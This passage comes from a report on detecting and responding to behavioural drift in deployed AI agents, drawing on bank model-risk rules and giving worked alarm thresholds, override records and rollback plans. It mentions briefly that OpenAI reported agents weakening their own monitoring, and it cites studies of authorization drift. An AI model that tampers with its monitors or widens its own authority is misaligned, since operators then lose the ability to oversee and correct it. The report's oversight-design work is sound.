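| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Claude Sonnet in a simulated workplace | Arose within runs, on tasks designed to allow it |
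| *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* | Several language models | Arose within runs, but the researchers kept only tasks where it appeared in at least two of eight runs |
| Zhang and Esposito | An agent in commercial use | Arose in use |

*ContextEcho* (2026), which is closer to real conditions than most studies, examined how models' manner changed over long programming sessions donated by volunteers. It found changes in models from ten organizations, but the size of the changes depended on which AI judge measured them, and the main results come from one session.

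Simulated figures can also be cited as if they were observed. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions in a simulation of 847 workflows. Marín and Chaudhary cite that median as observed data when they argue that operators have only hundreds of operations in which to act. Their own system has no quantitative test results yet.

Evidence from agents in real use remains scarce. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found that monitoring is more mature for input data than for agents' behaviour. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues next want to test in production whether their action monitor beats simpler methods, including the PSI and the CUSUM.

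## Deciding what happens after an alarm

An operator should decide most of how it will respond to a change in an agent before any alarm goes off. S&P's surveillance staff recommended public warnings 153 days before the agency issued its mass notice. After the crisis, American supervisors wrote guidance on how banks should manage their models. The current version leaves out AI agents, so operators mostly have to write their own rules.

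### What American supervisors ask for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the first guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both texts cover these practices:

- Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened, for example in a backtest.
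- Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still works as products, customers and markets change.
- Effective challenge is critical review by experts who are independent and have enough standing to get a model changed. S&P's surveillance staff had the expertise but apparently not the standing.
- An inventory lists the bank's models in enough detail to judge their risks.
- Banks also check the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

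SR 26-2 is looser than SR 11-7, which called for banks to review every model at least once a year. The new guidance lets the timing vary and drops a passage that called for banks to track how often staff overrode a model and whether the overrides improved results. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

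SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

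Examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations in June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled with the administration's new name for AI, announced a framework for the agency's examiners on 4 November. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026),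 a bank may set thresholds and escalation steps, test how it would suspend an agent and recover, and reassess the agent after a material change, though the framework requires none of these measures.

### Whether the lighter approach is enough

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in May that supervisors had stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its purpose and that AI may need a different approach. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that validating a generative AI model before release is nearly impossible because vendors update these models continuously. It also argues that a bank takes a risk by not using AI, because attackers won't wait for the bank to finish validating its models.

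The critics think the agencies removed one framework without providing another. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also an opinion piece, points out that SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents pass work to one another, it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

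Supervisors' remaining powers are also in dispute. In August the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe practices and formal supervisory criticism. The OCC (2026) presented the rule as a way to focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder.

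Continuous updates are a good reason not to rely on validation before release, but they also make monitoring after release more important. SR 26-2 excludes agents from its guidance on both. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for banks, asked for clarification to reduce barriers to AI, but still called the older guidance, SR 11-7, an effective foundation.

The finance cases show problems with both detailed rules and full discretion. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not update its model, partly because the law required it to put the details in a regulation, which is a reason to keep detailed methods out of rules. S&P could choose its own response, and it let commercial concerns influence that choice. A short rule requiring operators to write a response plan and record any departures from it would avoid much of both problems.

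### The British and European rules

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA asks these banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk and to have procedures for restricting a model and escalating exceptions. The statement's definition of a model includes qualitative output, so it can cover a system that writes text, whereas SR 26-2 covers only models that produce quantitative estimates.

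The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. A company using the system must also monitor it, and suspend its use if the company has reason to think it presents a risk. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, but fraud detection does not. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council both backed a delay to 2 December 2027.

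| Text | Does it cover AI agents? | Is it binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No | No | April 2026 |
| OCC examiner framework | Yes | No | November 2026 |
| SS1/23 | If they meet its definition of a model | Sets supervisors' expectations | May 2024 |
| EU AI Act, monitoring duty | If their use is high-risk | Yes | Expected December 2027 |

### Setting thresholds and responses

The Basel backtest ties each number of exceptions to a set increase in capital, so a bank knows the consequence in advance. An operator can do the same by working out how sure it needs to be before each response is worthwhile. Let c be the cost of a response if nothing is wrong, and b the net saving if the agent really has got worse. The response is worth taking if the probability p that the agent has got worse satisfies

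p > c / (b + c)

These costs are invented for a single agent.

| Response | Cost if nothing is wrong | Net saving if the agent has got worse | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit another 1,000 runs | $10,000 | $90,000 | 10% |
| Have a person approve risky actions | $20,000 | $60,000 | 25% |
| Return to the previous version | $150,000 | $100,000 | 60% |

Suppose, as in the CUSUM example, that the operator audits 1,000 runs a week and normally finds one serious failure. The operator is worried about a rise to three a week, and believes the rate is that high in 5% of weeks. If failures are independent, finding x failures in a week multiplies the odds of a real rise by 3ˣ × e⁻².

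| Failures found in a week | Chance that the rate has tripled | How often an unchanged agent reaches this count | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | Every 4 weeks | None |
| 3 | 16% | Every 12 weeks | Extra audit |
| 4 | 37% | Every 53 weeks | Human approval |
| 5 | 63% | Every 273 weeks | Previous version |

False alarms are the main difficulty. A company with 50 such agents would get about four needless extra audits a week, at a cost of $40,000. The assumption that agents are in the worse state in 5% of weeks is also a guess. If the true figure is only 1%, five failures would mean a 25% chance of a real rise in the failure rate, which is far too low to justify going back a version. An operator should therefore revise its thresholds as it learns how many alarms turn out to be real, but not while it is responding to an alarm.

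### Who may overrule an alarm

Some alarms will be wrong, so someone needs the authority to overrule them. An operator can avoid the conflict of interest that S&P's committee had by giving that authority to someone who isn't responsible for the agent's sales or release date.

Whoever overrules an alarm should sign a record of the reason, the evidence that would prove the decision wrong, and the date the decision expires. If nobody renews the decision by that date, the planned response takes effect. The original alarm should stay in the records, as backtesting exceptions did in 2020.

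A company can use these records to test the judgement of the people who overrule alarms. Suppose that 37% of alarms at a certain level are real, and that managers across a large company have overruled 20 alarms at that level. If they were choosing at random, about seven of the 20 would turn out to be real. They would get two or fewer real alarms by luck less than 1% of the time, so that result would suggest that the managers have information that the monitor doesn't use.

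The people who built an agent usually understand its faults best, so an independent reviewer may stop a harmless release or be slow to recognize a serious fault. The builders should therefore give evidence but not make the final decision. The agent should not be able to close an alarm or change a threshold, especially since OpenAI has reported agents that weakened their own monitoring.

### Restricting, rolling back or stopping an agent

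Restricting an agent means removing some permissions or requiring approval for some actions. It is often the best first step because the agent can continue safer work. Rolling back to an earlier version makes sense if the fault came with a release and the old version does better on the same tasks. If both versions fail, or operators can't contain the harm, they should stop the agent.

A mild response should also come early, because acting on an alarm later can make matters worse. By late 2007, it might have done so for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

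Stopping an agent can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through a task may leave a customer charged but without a refund, and a bank that switches off a security agent may be open to attack. Rolling back to the old version may bring back a security hole that the new one fixed. An operator should rehearse both stopping and rolling back, and know who will do the work while the agent is off.

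A monitoring plan also needs a rule for lifting a restriction. A return to normal readings can be misleading, as it was for banks' loss models when unemployment fell in 2020. In the weekly audit example, an agent whose failure rate has tripled still has a 42% chance of two failures or fewer in a single week. A better rule is to lift the restriction only if there are no more than six failures in 4,000 audited runs. A healthy agent would pass this test 89% of the time, and one that still had the fault would pass about 5% of the time.

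While a restriction is in force, auditors need to count the harmful actions that people refused to approve. Otherwise the agent will appear to improve because people are blocking its mistakes.

### When to re-test everything already deployed

When an operator improves a test after an incident, it should re-test every deployed agent that could have the fault, starting with those that could do the most harm. Applying the improved test only to new releases would repeat S&P's mistake of 2006, when the agency did not re-run its old ratings. To re-test them all, the operator needs a complete inventory of its agents, including those that staff set up themselves.

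Re-testing costs money and creates false alarms. Suppose a company has 200 agents, four of which have a newly discovered fault. If a test catches 80% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, it will flag about three faulty agents and ten sound ones. A second test with the same accuracy would flag two or three of those faulty agents again and probably no more than one of the sound ones, provided the two tests' errors are independent. The company can then limit expensive investigations to the agents that fail both tests.

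An operator should also re-test when the supplier changes the model, when the agent gets a new tool or permission, and when people start using it for a different kind of task. A yearly re-test of everything would catch changes that nobody recorded.

### Monitoring a supplier's model

Many companies build agents on another company's model. Lenders similarly rely on credit scores that other companies produce, and those companies can change how the scores are calculated, as VantageScore did in May 2020.

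A buyer should ask in the contract for notice of changes, a fixed version it can keep using for a stated period, and a few weeks when the old and new versions are both available, so it can run its stored tasks on each. SR 11-7 told banks to plan for losing a vendor's model altogether. The new guidance leaves this out, but it is still good advice.

A small buyer can't do much if the supplier refuses to share its test results or training data, but the buyer can still log its own agent's actions and repeat its stored tasks every week, whether or not the supplier has announced a change. Outside researchers found the errors in the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac model without the firms' own loan records. But a buyer's tests will probably miss a rare failure, so buyers of the same model would benefit from sharing incident reports.

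American banks may get new advice on what to do after an alarm. In November, federal agencies gave the public more time to comment on proposed guidance about suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### A response plan with three alarm levels

The plan below is for an imaginary bank whose agent issues refunds, and it uses the costs and failure rates above. Because rare disasters can go unnoticed in averages, a single especially serious event triggers the highest level regardless of the count.

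| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three failures in the weekly audit, or a significant drop on stored tasks | Four failures in the weekly audit, three in an extra audit, or a CUSUM total of 4 | Five failures in the weekly audit, four in an extra audit, or any refund to a stranger's account |
| Response | Audit another 1,000 runs within three working days | Staff approve every refund over $100, starting the same day | Return to the previous version within four hours, or stop the agent if that version has the same fault |
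| Who may overrule it | Head of monitoring | Chief risk officer, for up to seven days | Chief executive, for up to 24 hours, but never after a refund to a stranger |
| When it ends | The extra audit finds fewer than two failures | No more than six failures in 4,000 runs, counting refunds that staff refused | The corrected version passes the stored tasks, then meets the Level 2 standard with staff approving refunds |

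Suppose the weekly audit finds three failures. The chance that the failure rate has tripled is then 16%, so the bank orders the extra audit. If the extra audit finds one failure, the chance drops to 7% and the bank returns to normal monitoring. If it finds two, the chance is 19% and the bank audits another 1,000 runs. If it finds four, the chance rises to 68% and the bank goes straight to Level 3.

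The agent's product manager might object that unusual refund requests from a shopping holiday caused the alarm. The bank can check this by giving both versions of the agent the same requests. If only the new version fails, the holiday isn't the whole explanation, and the bank should go ahead with the rollback. If both fail, the rollback won't help, and staff should handle those requests until the bank has a fix.
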